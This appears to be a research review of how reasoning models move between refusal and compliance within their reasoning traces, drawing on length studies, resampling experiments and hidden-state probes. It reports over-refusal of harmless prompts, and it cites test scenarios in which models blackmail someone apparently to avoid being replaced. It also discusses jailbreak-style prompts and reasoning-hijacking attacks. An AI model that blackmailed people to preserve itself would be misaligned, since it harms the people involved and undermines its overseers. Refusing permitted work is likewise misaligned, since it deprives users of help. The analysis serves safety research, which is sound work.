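Each time a model reconsiders a refusal, it has another chance to comply. If it stops reconsidering once it finds a reason to help but continues after finding a reason to refuse, its longest traces should tend to end in compliance. Several groups have compared long and short reasoning on harmful requests, and their results conflict.

A small pilot experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that longer traces end in compliance. The experiment tested s1-32B, a larger relative of s1.1-7B, on 100 harmful requests. The model complied with 27% when its reasoning was only a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

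By contrast, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-OSS models became safer when set to reason harder. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 reasoning models and concluded that longer responses are not harmful in themselves. Ri and colleagues forced models to keep thinking after they would have stopped, and the answers hardly changed. But *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* reports that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 writes longer traces than R1 and refuses fewer harmful prompts.

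| Source | Why some traces were longer | Models | Result with longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Placeholder, normal trace, or a prompt asking for more | s1-32B | Compliance rises: 27%, 51%, 80% |
| Fu and colleagues | Effort set to low, medium or high | GPT-OSS-20B | Safe answers rise: 7%, 60%, 76% |
| Gao and colleagues | Natural differences between models | 19 models | Slightly lower risk |
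| Ri and colleagues | Traces cut short or forced to continue | Four open models | Compliance rises in three and falls in one, then levels off |
| *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* | Natural difference between two models | R1 and a distilled model | Refusals of harmful prompts fall from 85% to 65% |

### What the experiments varied

With 100 prompts, each percentage in the pilot has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the rise from 27% to 80% is probably not due to chance. But the three conditions differ in more than length. In the shortest, the model has almost no trace and answers much like a chat model, and in the longest, it reads a different prompt. The pilot also covers only harmful requests, so it can't show whether more reasoning makes the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more willing to answer anything.

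Fu and colleagues studied a different problem, in which the user asks a neutral question and the model has to infer the unstated harmful aim from information scattered through a text. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B's traces averaged 311 characters. In 72.7% of cases, it put the pieces together, failed to recognize the result as harmful, and answered. At high effort, traces averaged 3,884 characters and that share fell to 13.0%. The share of cases in which the model gave a warning but still complied fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%.

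Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from noticing unstated harm, which takes some thinking. That is quite different from wavering over a request the model has already recognized as harmful. When the same requests appeared in plain words, both GPT-OSS models gave safe answers at least 98% of the time at every text length, so there was almost no room for extra effort to help. Fu and colleagues also count an answer as unsafe only if it gets the top score for fulfilling the harmful aim, so a partly harmful answer can count as safe.

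Each increase in effort helps less than the one before, at least on short inputs. With no surrounding text, the larger GPT-OSS-120B gave safe answers 72% of the time at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. In texts of 64,000 tokens, the figures were 12%, 40% and 63%. Fu and colleagues varied effort only on GPT-OSS models, which had been trained to reason about a safety policy, so the result may not hold for a model like s1-32B.

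Ri and colleagues varied the length of traces while keeping the prompt the same. In some runs, they cut each trace at a fraction of its natural length and made the model answer from there. In others, they blocked the marker that ends thinking, so the model had to keep thinking. Up to the natural end, more thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-reasoning more compliant on both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Past the natural end, the rates of complying with harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones didn't change much.

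Forcing a model to answer halfway through a thought, or to continue after it has finished, is the best of the designs for isolating length. But the model rarely had to do either in training, so it may behave differently than it would in a trace that happens to be short or long.

The results for GPT-OSS-20B agree with Fu and colleagues' finding that more reasoning makes the model safer. But in Ri and colleagues' data, the model also refuses more harmless prompts as its reasoning gets longer, so some of its added safety may be general caution. Fu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal at different effort levels.

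Turning thinking off creates an even larger difference in trace length. Ri and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without, then compared the majority outcome of each set. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same outcome, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where the outcome changed, thinking mostly shifted GPT-OSS-20B toward refusal and the other three models toward compliance.

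Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison across the Qwen3 family and found that the effect depended on size. Thinking made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier, but it made mid-sized models safer. Qwen3-8B is near the middle of that range, yet Ri and colleagues found that thinking made it more compliant. The prompts may explain the disagreement, since most of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts are jailbreak attempts, while Gao and colleagues sampled a broader mix of harmful queries at three levels of severity.

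### Length in SafeRBench

The SafeRBench result on length is weaker evidence than it sounds, because its measure isn't simply length. Gao and colleagues define "response complexity" as the square root of the total number of tokens multiplied by the average number of tokens per sentence. For a response with T tokens and S sentences, this works out as

√(T × T/S) = T/√S

A model's score rises by about 41% if it doubles its output by writing twice as many sentences, and by the same amount if it keeps its token count unchanged but uses half as many sentences. Repeated reconsideration would mostly add sentences, and the measure can't distinguish this from a tendency to write longer sentences.

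Complexity correlates with the risk level of the answer at about −0.53, which Gao and colleagues call weak. The correlation also appears to be across models, with one data point for each, and it is a poor guide to any one model's risk level. Of the two models with the highest complexity scores, Qwen3-0.6B (51.3) has the second-highest risk level of the 19, at 65.4 out of 100, while Qwen3-30B-A3B (50.3) has the lowest, at 3.2.

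Even a strong correlation across models would not answer the question about flips, because safer models might write longer responses on average even if, within each model, the longest traces were the most likely to end in compliance.

### Other reasons for long compliant traces

Trace length and compliance can be correlated without either causing the other. A request that is hard to classify gives a model more to discuss, and it probably also leads to more flips and more wrong decisions. Length, flips and wrong decisions would then rise together across a set of prompts. Comparing long and short rollouts of the same model on the same prompt would control for prompt difficulty, but none of the studies in the table reports this comparison. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* uses matched prompts to compare types of trace, not lengths.

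Compliance can also make a trace longer. To answer a harmful request, a model has to work out the content of the answer, often in the trace. A refusal needs no such planning. Yamaguchi and colleagues print a refusal by GPT-OSS-20B whose trace includes a statement that the request is disallowed, the name of the relevant policy, and the conclusion that the model must refuse. A fair test would count only the sentences before the model starts work on the task.

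Planning probably doesn't explain the whole difference in average trace length between R1 (3,533 characters) and its distilled model (4,729). Suppose refusing traces had the same average length in both models, as did compliant traces, and only the proportion of each differed. The distilled model complies with harmful prompts 20 percentage points more often, so compliant traces would have to be about 6,000 characters longer than refusing ones (1,196 / 0.20), or more than three times as long, to produce the difference. If the averages also cover the harmless prompts, which both models refuse 8% of the time, the difference in compliance is only 10 points, and refusing traces would need a negative length. The distilled model therefore seems to write longer traces in general.

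That still doesn't show that the extra length causes the extra compliance, because the two models also differ in size and training. R1 has 671 billion parameters and the distilled model has 32 billion, and only R1 went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* attributes the difference to training and notes that DeepSeek-V3, a chat model of R1's size, is no better than the distilled model at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. V3 was trained differently from both, so this is only indirect evidence that size isn't the explanation.

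Another problem is that asking a model to think longer may itself change the answer. An instruction to work through a request step by step can suggest that the model is supposed to comply. The instruction may also fail to change the length as intended, because *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 can't control how long its reasoning is.

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* shows that such an instruction can have a large effect. Seven reasoning models received a system prompt telling them to answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning. Five kept writing traces anyway, but most of these five still became worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts. R1's refusal rate was 77 points higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones without the instruction, and 55 points higher with it. For GPT-5 Nano, the gap fell from 53 points to 22. The traces may have become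 shorter, so length could have played some part. But the result makes it hard to attribute the pilot's rise from 51% to 80% to longer reasoning alone. Effort settings raise the same difficulty, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, because they may also affect a model's style, its self-correction and how readily it applies its safety policy.

The longest traces often run into a token limit, and researchers treat them differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded unfinished traces when they measured variation in refusal, but in a separate experiment on the model's internal activity they scored unfinished outputs 0, the same as a refusal. Ri and colleagues closed unfinished traces and made the model answer. If the traces with the most flips are also the longest, excluding them removes the cases of interest, and scoring them as refusals makes long reasoning look safer than it is. The limit hardly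 affects Ri and colleagues' main results, because so few traces reached it.

### A two-state model of reconsidering

A simple model shows what it would take for reconsideration to favor compliance. The numbers here are illustrations, not data. Suppose that at every step a trace stands at either refusal or compliance. From refusal it moves to compliance with probability a, and from compliance it moves back with probability b. If pₙ is the chance that it stands at compliance after n steps, then

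pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 − b) + (1 − pₙ)a = a + (1 − a − b)pₙ

The chance stops changing when it reaches a/(a + b), because moves in the two directions then balance. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from that level by (1 − a − b). A trace that starts at refusal, with p₀ = 0, therefore has

pₙ = (a/(a + b))(1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ)

In a variant, compliance ends the trace but refusal doesn't. The trace ends in compliance unless it stays at refusal for all n steps, so the chance of compliance is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. The chance b of flipping back to refusal no longer matters.

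| Case | a | b | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at refusal | 0.10 | 0.05 | 37% | 64% | 67% |
| Starts at refusal, rates swapped | 0.05 | 0.10 | 19% | 32% | 33% |
| Starts at compliance | 0.10 | 0.05 | 81% | 68% | 67% |
| Compliance ends the trace | 0.10 | – | 41% | 88% | 100% |
| Compliance ends the trace, lower rate | 0.05 | – | 23% | 64% | 100% |

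In the second row, the model is twice as likely to switch from compliance to refusal as from refusal to compliance. Compliance still rises with length, but only because every trace starts at refusal, which puts the compliance rate at zero to begin with. A higher compliance rate in longer traces therefore does not by itself show that reconsidering favors compliance. The level at which compliance settles is more informative.

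The third row uses the same rates as the first, but compliance falls with length because the trace starts in compliance rather than refusal. This difference could explain part of the conflict between the pilot and Fu and colleagues' results. When a request is plainly harmful, the model usually detects the harm at once and starts near refusal, so more thinking can only move it toward compliance. When the harm is hidden, the model starts out complying, and more thinking gives it a chance to detect the harm.

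Starting points can't explain everything, though. If length alone caused the rise to 80% in the pilot, compliance must settle at 80% or higher, which requires a to be at least four times b (unless compliance ends the trace). In Fu and colleagues' tests, unsafe answers from GPT-OSS-20B fell to 24%, which requires b to be at least about three times a. The pilot's model would therefore have to be more likely to flip from refusal to compliance than back, and GPT-OSS-20B the reverse. That is plausible, since only GPT-OSS learned to reason about a safety policy.

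Real traces can end on either side. Suppose a trace at refusal ends with probability r at each step, and a trace at compliance ends with probability c. Starting from refusal, the chance that it eventually ends in compliance is

ac / (ac + r(b + c))

Suppose a trace starts in refusal and, at each step, switches from refusal to compliance with probability a = 0.10 and back with probability b = 0.05. While in compliance, it ends with probability c = 0.10. If it is equally likely to end while in refusal (r = 0.10), 40% of traces end in compliance. That share falls to 18% if r = 0.30 and rises to 77% if r = 0.02. A model can therefore be twice as likely to switch from refusal to compliance as the reverse and still refuse most of the time, if its traces tend to end soon after they reach a refusal.

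For this purpose, a decision to help can count as an ending even if the trace continues for many more sentences. The reconsideration is over once the model has started planning its answer and is no longer weighing whether to give it.

Fixed rates seem too simple to explain the flip counts. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a trace of 20 steps that starts at refusal has about 1.5 flips on average, close to the 1.43 that Ri and colleagues counted for Olmo-3-7B-Think. But only 12% of such traces would have no flips, or 36% if they started at compliance. In Ri and colleagues' data, at least 66% had none, so the rates must differ between prompts or fall as a trace goes on. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested one distilled model on prompts they had selected for varied results, and found that the outcome often settled within the first sentence. Later reconsideration would then change little.

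### Which rates would have to differ

A model that starts at refusal would need one of two biases for reconsidering to usually end in compliance. It could abandon refusals much more readily than decisions to help, so that a is well above b, and keep reconsidering long enough for this difference to affect the outcome. Or it could be much more likely to stop reconsidering after deciding to help than after deciding to refuse, so that c is well above r. In either case, the model would also have to remain open to changing its decision late in the trace.

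None of these studies reports the rates. Counting flips in each direction wouldn't be enough to estimate them, because flips alternate. A trace that turns toward compliance three times must turn back toward refusal at least twice, whatever its bias. To estimate a, researchers would have to divide the number of flips away from refusal by the number of sentences the trace spent in refusal. To estimate b, they would do the same with flips away from compliance and sentences spent in compliance. Ri and colleagues' sentence labels would allow this calculation, though the results would describe only changes in the text.

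*HarmThoughts* comes close to measuring b, since it records whether cautious language returns soon after a model begins the harmful task. But it leaves out traces that ended in a clean refusal, so an estimate of b from it would be too low.

Ri and colleagues' forced continuations come closest to a direct test. If models could reverse refusals but not decisions to help, making them think past their natural stopping point should keep turning refusals into compliance. The compliance rate barely moved, which is evidence against that bias in the four models they tested. However, a could still be higher than b, because the compliance rate might already have levelled off by the time the models would normally stop. Equal numbers of traces could then be switching in each direction without changing the average. Tracking individual traces past their natural end would show whether this happens.

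## Whether flips change the answer: resampling experiments

Resampling can show whether a flip changed the answer. Researchers cut a trace at a chosen point, generate many endings from there, and see how often the model refuses.

With this method, Ri and colleagues found that most flips had no measurable effect, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the trace as a whole influences refusal. The two results are compatible, but to see why, we need to look closely at the prompts each group used and what they had the model do after the cut.

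### How resampling works

Take the trace about the grandmother's diary. In sentence 2 the model leans toward refusing, and in sentence 3 it writes "But wait" and turns toward helping. An experimenter can test that flip in four steps:

1. Keep the prompt and the first two sentences, delete the rest, and generate 100 endings.
2. Count the refusals among the 100 final answers.
3. Put sentence 3 back and generate another 100 endings.
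4. Compare the two refusal rates.

If the model refuses 70 times without sentence 3 and 40 times with it, the sentence made refusal less likely. Comparing just one ending with the sentence and one without it would show very little, which is why *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is a poor basis for claims about what caused a model's decision.

The experimenter can produce an ending in two ways. One is to close the thinking block at the cut, so that the model has to answer at once. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this after every step of a trace to record how the model would answer if stopped there. The other is to let the model resume thinking, finish the trace, and then answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Thought Anchors* to find the sentences that matter most in mathematical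 reasoning. In this report, the stop-now rate is the share of refusals among immediate answers, and the eventual rate is the share among answers given after further thinking.

### How soon immediate answers agree

Ri and colleagues first measured how much the answer still varies once part of a trace is in place. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and generated eight answers from every cut. They describe truncating the trace and then generating final responses, which suggests that the model answered without further thinking. (They say so explicitly about their experiment on trace length.)

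Each cut gets a score of 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among its eight answers. The score is 0 if all eight answers agree, 0.44 if one differs from the other seven, and 1 if they split evenly. Ri and colleagues call the average of these scores "continuation variance".

Even if every answer were a coin toss, the average would be below 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly. Suppose each of n answers is a refusal with probability p. The observed share q then has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, so the mean of q² is p² + p(1 − p)/n. The expected score is therefore

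4(p − p² − p(1 − p)/n) = 4p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n)

For a fair coin and eight answers, this is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

All four models scored below 0.2 after only 20% of the trace, and the scores fell further at later cuts. Because these scores are averages, even a score as low as 0.2 could mean either that every cut trace leans about 94% to 6% one way, or that 77% of them are completely settled and the other 23% are still equally likely to go either way (0.2 / 0.875 = 0.23).

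Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes a model's early decision. Continuation variance alone can't establish this. If all eight answers sampled from a trace are refusals at the 20% cut and all eight are compliant at the end, the variance is 0 at both points. Some traces probably do reverse like this, since average compliance shifts as the cut moves later in the same paper's experiment on length. Testing whether a particular passage matters requires comparing two points in the same trace.

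### The effect of a single flip

That is what Ri and colleagues did next. They cut each trace just before and just after every flip and generated 100 answers from each cut. They then calculated

shift = s × (refusal rate after − refusal rate before)

where s is +1 for a flip toward refusal and −1 for a flip toward compliance. A positive shift means that the answers moved in the same direction as the text.

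They classified each flip in two ways. It is locked if at least 95% of the answers sampled before it already fall on one side. It is meaningful if the refusal rate changes by a statistically significant amount, and performative if it doesn't. Two invented flips toward compliance show how this works:

| | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Shift | Locked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
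| Flip A | 0.97 | 0.95 | −(0.95 − 0.97) = 0.02 | Yes | Performative |
| Flip B | 0.80 | 0.30 | −(0.30 − 0.80) = 0.50 | No | Meaningful |

Ri and colleagues don't name their significance test, but any standard test would give the same results. With 100 answers on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03 for flip A and 0.07 for flip B. Flip A's shift is less than one standard error, and flip B's is about seven.

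The verdicts are less clear for flips between these extremes. A flip that lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 40% has a real effect, but a test with 100 answers per side would usually not detect it, so the flip would count as performative. A drop from 100% to 94% would probably count as meaningful, although the model still refuses nearly every time.

Between 71% and 92% of flips were performative, depending on the model, and the large majority were performative on both harmful and harmless prompts. Between 73% and 77% of flips happened when the outcome was already locked. When a flip had a significant effect, the answers moved in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time. If the significant shifts were due to chance, about half would have gone the other way, so most of them are probably real.

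Ri and colleagues also give the number of meaningful flips per trace, which shows how the models differ:

| Model | Flips per trace | Meaningful flips per trace | Meaningful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

(The last column is the third divided by the second.) The number of flips varies more than fourfold between models, but the number of meaningful flips varies only about twofold. The additional flips in the models that flip most are mainly ones that have no effect. Labelling errors may explain part of this, since they would add false flips, which should not affect the answer.

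Locking explains many of the performative flips, but not all of them. At least 23% of each model's flips came while the outcome was still open, but only about 8% of Qwen3-8B's flips were meaningful, so roughly two-thirds or more of its flips at open points had no measurable effect. These flips are better evidence for prefix completion than the locked ones, because the answer could easily have changed but didn't.

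In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, about 29% of flips were meaningful but at most 27% happened at open points, so a few meaningful flips must have shifted the answers from a locked position. These shifts may have been as small as a drop from 100% to 94%.

The figure of 73% to 77% should also be compared with the share of all points in a trace that are locked. If nearly all points are locked, most flips can occur at locked points even when a flip is more likely at an open one. Suppose 90% of points are locked and a flip is three times as likely at an open point as at a locked one. Then 75% of flips will occur at locked points (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)).

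Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern on multiple-choice quiz questions. They used a probe to estimate DeepSeek-R1's confidence in its answer throughout each trace. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the model was highly confident from start to finish, and 4.5% in the others. Reconsidering can therefore be a sign that a question is hard for the model, even if reconsidering doesn't change the answer.

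In their ICML 2026 abstract, Ri and colleagues give a different headline figure, reporting that flips have limited or no influence in at least 85% of traces. The figure is a share of traces rather than flips. If it includes traces with no flips, which make up 66% to 85% of the total, it is much less striking than it sounds.

### Text inserted during thinking

Later text in the trace can change the outcome, at least sometimes. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that safety reminders in the trace play a pivotal role, and built a defense that inserts them. When Ri and colleagues tried this defense on Olmo-3-7B-Think, the harmful-compliance rate fell from 70.6% to 32.5%, but over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 44.9%. On Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance fell much less, from 86.9% to 80.8%.

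The result shows that the answer isn't always fixed before thinking begins, at least for Olmo-3-7B-Think. It doesn't show that a late "but wait" matters, because an inserted reminder differs from a flip the model writes itself. The software can add up to three reminders, and it adds them when the model's uncertainty about the next word suddenly drops, which can happen early in a trace.

### Fixing the whole trace

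Yamaguchi and colleagues asked how much the trace as a whole matters. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks, and added 500 more borderline ones for this comparison because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. For each prompt, a model wrote five traces and then five answers from each complete trace, for 25 answers in all. An automated grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), taking into account how specific and convincing it was.

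If the trace matters, answers should vary less within one trace than across all the traces for a prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured this with the average standard deviation of the scores:

| Model | Across all answers to a prompt | Within one trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
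| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Holding the trace fixed removes about half of the variation in the two R1 models, somewhat less in Qwen3-8B, and nearly all of it in GPT-OSS-20B.

Some of this reduction would occur even if the trace had no influence, because the standard deviation of five scores tends to be lower than that of 25. If a model refuses 24 times and complies once, the standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. Four of the five traces then have a standard deviation of 0 and the other has 0.4. Their average is 0.08, which is 59% lower than 0.196, whichever trace the compliant answer came from. When answers are split evenly, this effect is only about 12%. The average reductions for the first three models are therefore hard to interpret.

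Individual prompts provide stronger evidence. On one request about fraud, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's five traces scored 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and each trace got the same score in all ten of its runs. If the trace didn't matter and every answer were a coin toss, the chance that all five traces would give unanimous answers would be about one in a million, even with only five answers per trace. The prompt was the same every time, so the difference must have come from the traces.

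### Where the outcome settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the trace where this happens. They selected prompts for which answers varied widely across traces (a standard deviation of at least 0.43) but hardly at all within them (0.03 or less on average). From these they drew 32 prompts each for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They cut the traces after each sentence and had the model resume thinking ten times from every cut.

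For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation fell sharply near the start and stayed low. In many cases it had almost disappeared after the first sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually throughout the trace.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then gave R1-Distill-Llama-8B different opening sentences for the same request and generated 15 continuations from each. Openings that meant nearly the same thing, and differed mainly in how they framed who was asking, could lead to opposite outcomes. On one prompt, the average compliance score was 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after another. After other openings, the outcome was less predictable, with averages between 0.3 and 0.6. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, perhaps because both models learned from R1's traces. They did not test that explanation directly, and tried the transfer in only one direction.

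An opening sentence of this kind contains no argument for or against helping. A person weighing a rule probably would not reach opposite conclusions because they restated the question slightly differently. So on these prompts, the trace determines whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses or complies, but not through deliberation.

GPT-OSS-20B differs from the other models in both sets of experiments. Its outcomes settle gradually in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, and it has the largest share of meaningful flips in Ri and colleagues' data. Its training in reasoning about a policy could explain both results, but so could its size, since it is the largest model in both studies. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not label stances, so the gradual change could come from the model flipping, recalling a rule, or reading the request more closely.

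### All prompts and selected prompts

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of prompts. Ri and colleagues average over all their prompts, including many on which the model gives the same verdict every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence results cover only prompts on which the verdict depends on the trace.

Such prompts are uncommon for GPT-OSS-20B. Its average standard deviation across all prompts is 0.045, and each selected prompt has at least 0.43, so at most about 10% of prompts can qualify (0.045 / 0.43). If 10% of the prompts in a pool were like this, and the outcome on all of them was still 50/50 after 20% of the trace, they would add only about 0.09 to continuation variance. An average below 0.2 is therefore compatible with a minority of prompts on which GPT-OSS-20B decides during the trace whether to refuse.

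By the same calculation, up to half of the prompts could qualify for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Ri and colleagues didn't run their flip test on that model, but it settles early, much as they found in theirs.

### Stopping the trace and letting it continue

The experiments also differ in what the model does after the cut. Ri and colleagues measured the stop-now rate, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence experiment measured the eventual rate. Work on mathematics shows that the two rates can differ widely.

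Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, inserted a sentence at 90 points where a small distilled model already had the right answer to a problem. The sentence claimed that the model had made an error and gave a wrong answer. When the model could continue thinking, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the inserted sentence. When it had to answer at once, it was right 32.2% of the time, so testing only immediate answers would have overstated the sentence's effect on the final answer.

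A stop-now test can also miss a sentence that matters. In one of Bogdan and colleagues' problems, the model has to find how many binary digits a number has. It is heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it starts a conversion in sentence 13 that leads to the right answer, 19. Accuracy jumps at that sentence if the model can continue from there, but the sentence seems to contribute nothing if the model has to answer immediately, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

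The method also changed which kinds of sentence looked important across Bogdan and colleagues' ten problems. Calculations had the largest effect on immediate answers, while planning and backtracking had the largest effect on eventual ones. A flip that begins with "but wait" closely resembles backtracking, so Ri and colleagues' method may be poorly suited to detecting its influence.

An outcome is locked at a given point in the trace if the model would almost always give the same verdict when made to answer there. Suppose the model refuses 97 times out of 100 when made to answer right after "so I should decline", but might end up helping in 40 of 100 continuations if allowed to keep thinking. The outcome would count as locked at that point, even though the model would eventually refuse only about 60% of the time.

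*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) repeatedly interrupted reasoning traces on mathematics problems to ask for an answer, until successive answers agreed. In half of the traces where answers agreed, they did so within the first tenth of the trace. Those early answers were right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model finished its reasoning. In the first tenth of a trace, two wordings of the request also produced different answers 54% of the time, even though the preceding text was identical. An early answer can thus be a placeholder that the model produces because it was asked for one.

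The two rates don't always differ. Without inserting anything, Zhou and colleagues also examined 379 points where the immediate answer was right. All four continuations kept that answer at 348 of them.

Where Ri and colleagues made the cuts partly protects their design against this objection. Each flip ends where the next one begins, so the last cut comes after the final sentence that takes a side, when the trace is nearly complete. If every flip in a trace is performative, the answers just before the first flip and near the end are usually much the same, although several small shifts could add up without any one being significant.

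For such a trace, the reasoning after the first flip probably did not change the outcome. But that reasoning is only one of many possible continuations, and another could have led to the opposite outcome. Ri and colleagues don't report how often this happens, though they could estimate it from their existing traces by counting how many were locked on one side at some point and ended on the other.

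### When the same flip comes back

Macar and colleagues describe a different problem with letting the model continue. If an experimenter removes a sentence and the model resumes thinking, it often writes something similar a little later. Endings generated with and without the sentence then both contain its content, so the sentence looks unimportant.

Suppose a model complies 70% of the time if its trace contains a certain flip toward compliance and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If 80% of the continuations resampled from just before the flip include it anyway, the compliance rate from that point is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%. Comparing this with 70% gives an effect of 12 points, instead of the 60-point difference between traces with and without the flip, and a test with 100 rollouts per side would often fail to detect it.

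Macar and colleagues solve this by using only continuations in which the content never returns. They applied the method to test scenarios in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being replaced. Sentences that planned the blackmail affected the decision more than sentences about self-preservation, which had almost no effect. As in Ri and colleagues' result, the stated reasons had less influence than their wording suggested.

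In another experiment, though, the model's reasons did affect its answer. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to invite a job candidate to an interview, then had it continue reasoning from each sentence of its traces. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed it strongly toward saying no. Although Qwen3-8B has the smallest share of meaningful flips in Ri and colleagues' data, its reasoning can evidently influence a yes-or-no decision in other settings. However, Macar and colleagues chose prompts on which the model's answers varied, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did.

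Neither Ri and colleagues nor Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the corresponding test for flips, which would let the model continue from both sides of each flip and exclude continuations in which the flip returns. One obvious obstacle is the amount of computation required. Ri and colleagues' counts imply about 7,200 flips across the four models, and a full trace takes far more computation than a short answer.

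It is also uncertain how well the results from mathematics apply to refusals. A model usually can't give the right answer to a hard problem before doing the calculation, so its early answers are often wrong. But it can refuse a plainly harmful request without working anything out first, so the stop-now and eventual rates may be close for such requests. They are more likely to differ when the harm is hidden, as in Fu and colleagues' tests.

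## What the model's internal activity shows during a flip

Resampling shows the effect of a flip only through the answers that follow it. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its internal computation. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token. If a flip is a real change of course, the hidden states before and after it should differ in some way related to refusal.

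A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts something about the run, such as whether the model will refuse in the end. Researchers usually report its quality as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen run that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen run that ended in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always scores the refusing run higher gets 1.

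### Predicting the answer from the first token

Ri and colleagues ran their four models once on each of 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts, and recorded the last-layer hidden state of the first token in each trace. A probe using only this state predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97 when the two types were mixed together, but that task is easier because a probe can score higher by recognizing harmful prompts, which a model may refuse more often.

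The first token's text was almost useless for the same purpose. A probe given only that text scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the mixed prompts, probably because models open most of their traces similarly. The hidden state reflects the prompt the model has just read as well as the token.

A probe could also do well by detecting which benchmark a prompt comes from, since GPT-OSS-20B refuses 58% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and 3% in another. But a classifier given only the benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.67 for this model across the three benchmarks in the main harmless set, so this shortcut can't explain most of the result.

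Ri and colleagues then trained probes at 20 positions in the prompt. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. They infer that the outcome forms as the model finishes reading the prompt and then carries over into the trace.

### Why a predictable answer may still be open

A probe can predict refusal with a high AUROC even when the model hasn't made a decision. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts nine times out of ten and the other half one time out of ten. A probe that only distinguishes the two halves has an AUROC of 0.90 (0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1), even though the model could still either refuse or comply on every prompt.

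The first-token probe also can't distinguish between rollouts that share a prompt and a first token, because the model's hidden states depend only on the text so far. Given Yamaguchi and colleagues' fraud request, R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused after three traces and complied after two. If all five traces began with the same token, the probe would make the same prediction for each and get at least two wrong. It can measure how the model tends to respond to a prompt, but not whether the model will refuse after a particular trace.

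Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that even an answer that never varies could come from deliberation in each trace. The claim that models settle the outcome early therefore depends on resampling as well as on the probe.

The probe also makes a fair number of mistakes. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) was between 76% and 88%. The share of errors is roughly as large as the share of traces with a flip, so the errors could be mostly on those traces. Ri and colleagues report accuracy over all runs together. Separate figures for traces with and without flips would show whether the outcome is harder to predict when the model flips.

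### The low middle of the trace

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart refusing and complying traces are at 100 evenly spaced positions, from the first token of the trace to the last. At each position t they calculated

J(t) = |μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)|² / W(t)

where μ_R and μ_C are the average hidden states of traces that end in refusal and in compliance, and W is the total variance within the two groups. J is high at the first token, low through the body of the trace, and high again at the end. This U shape appeared in all four models and in five others, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

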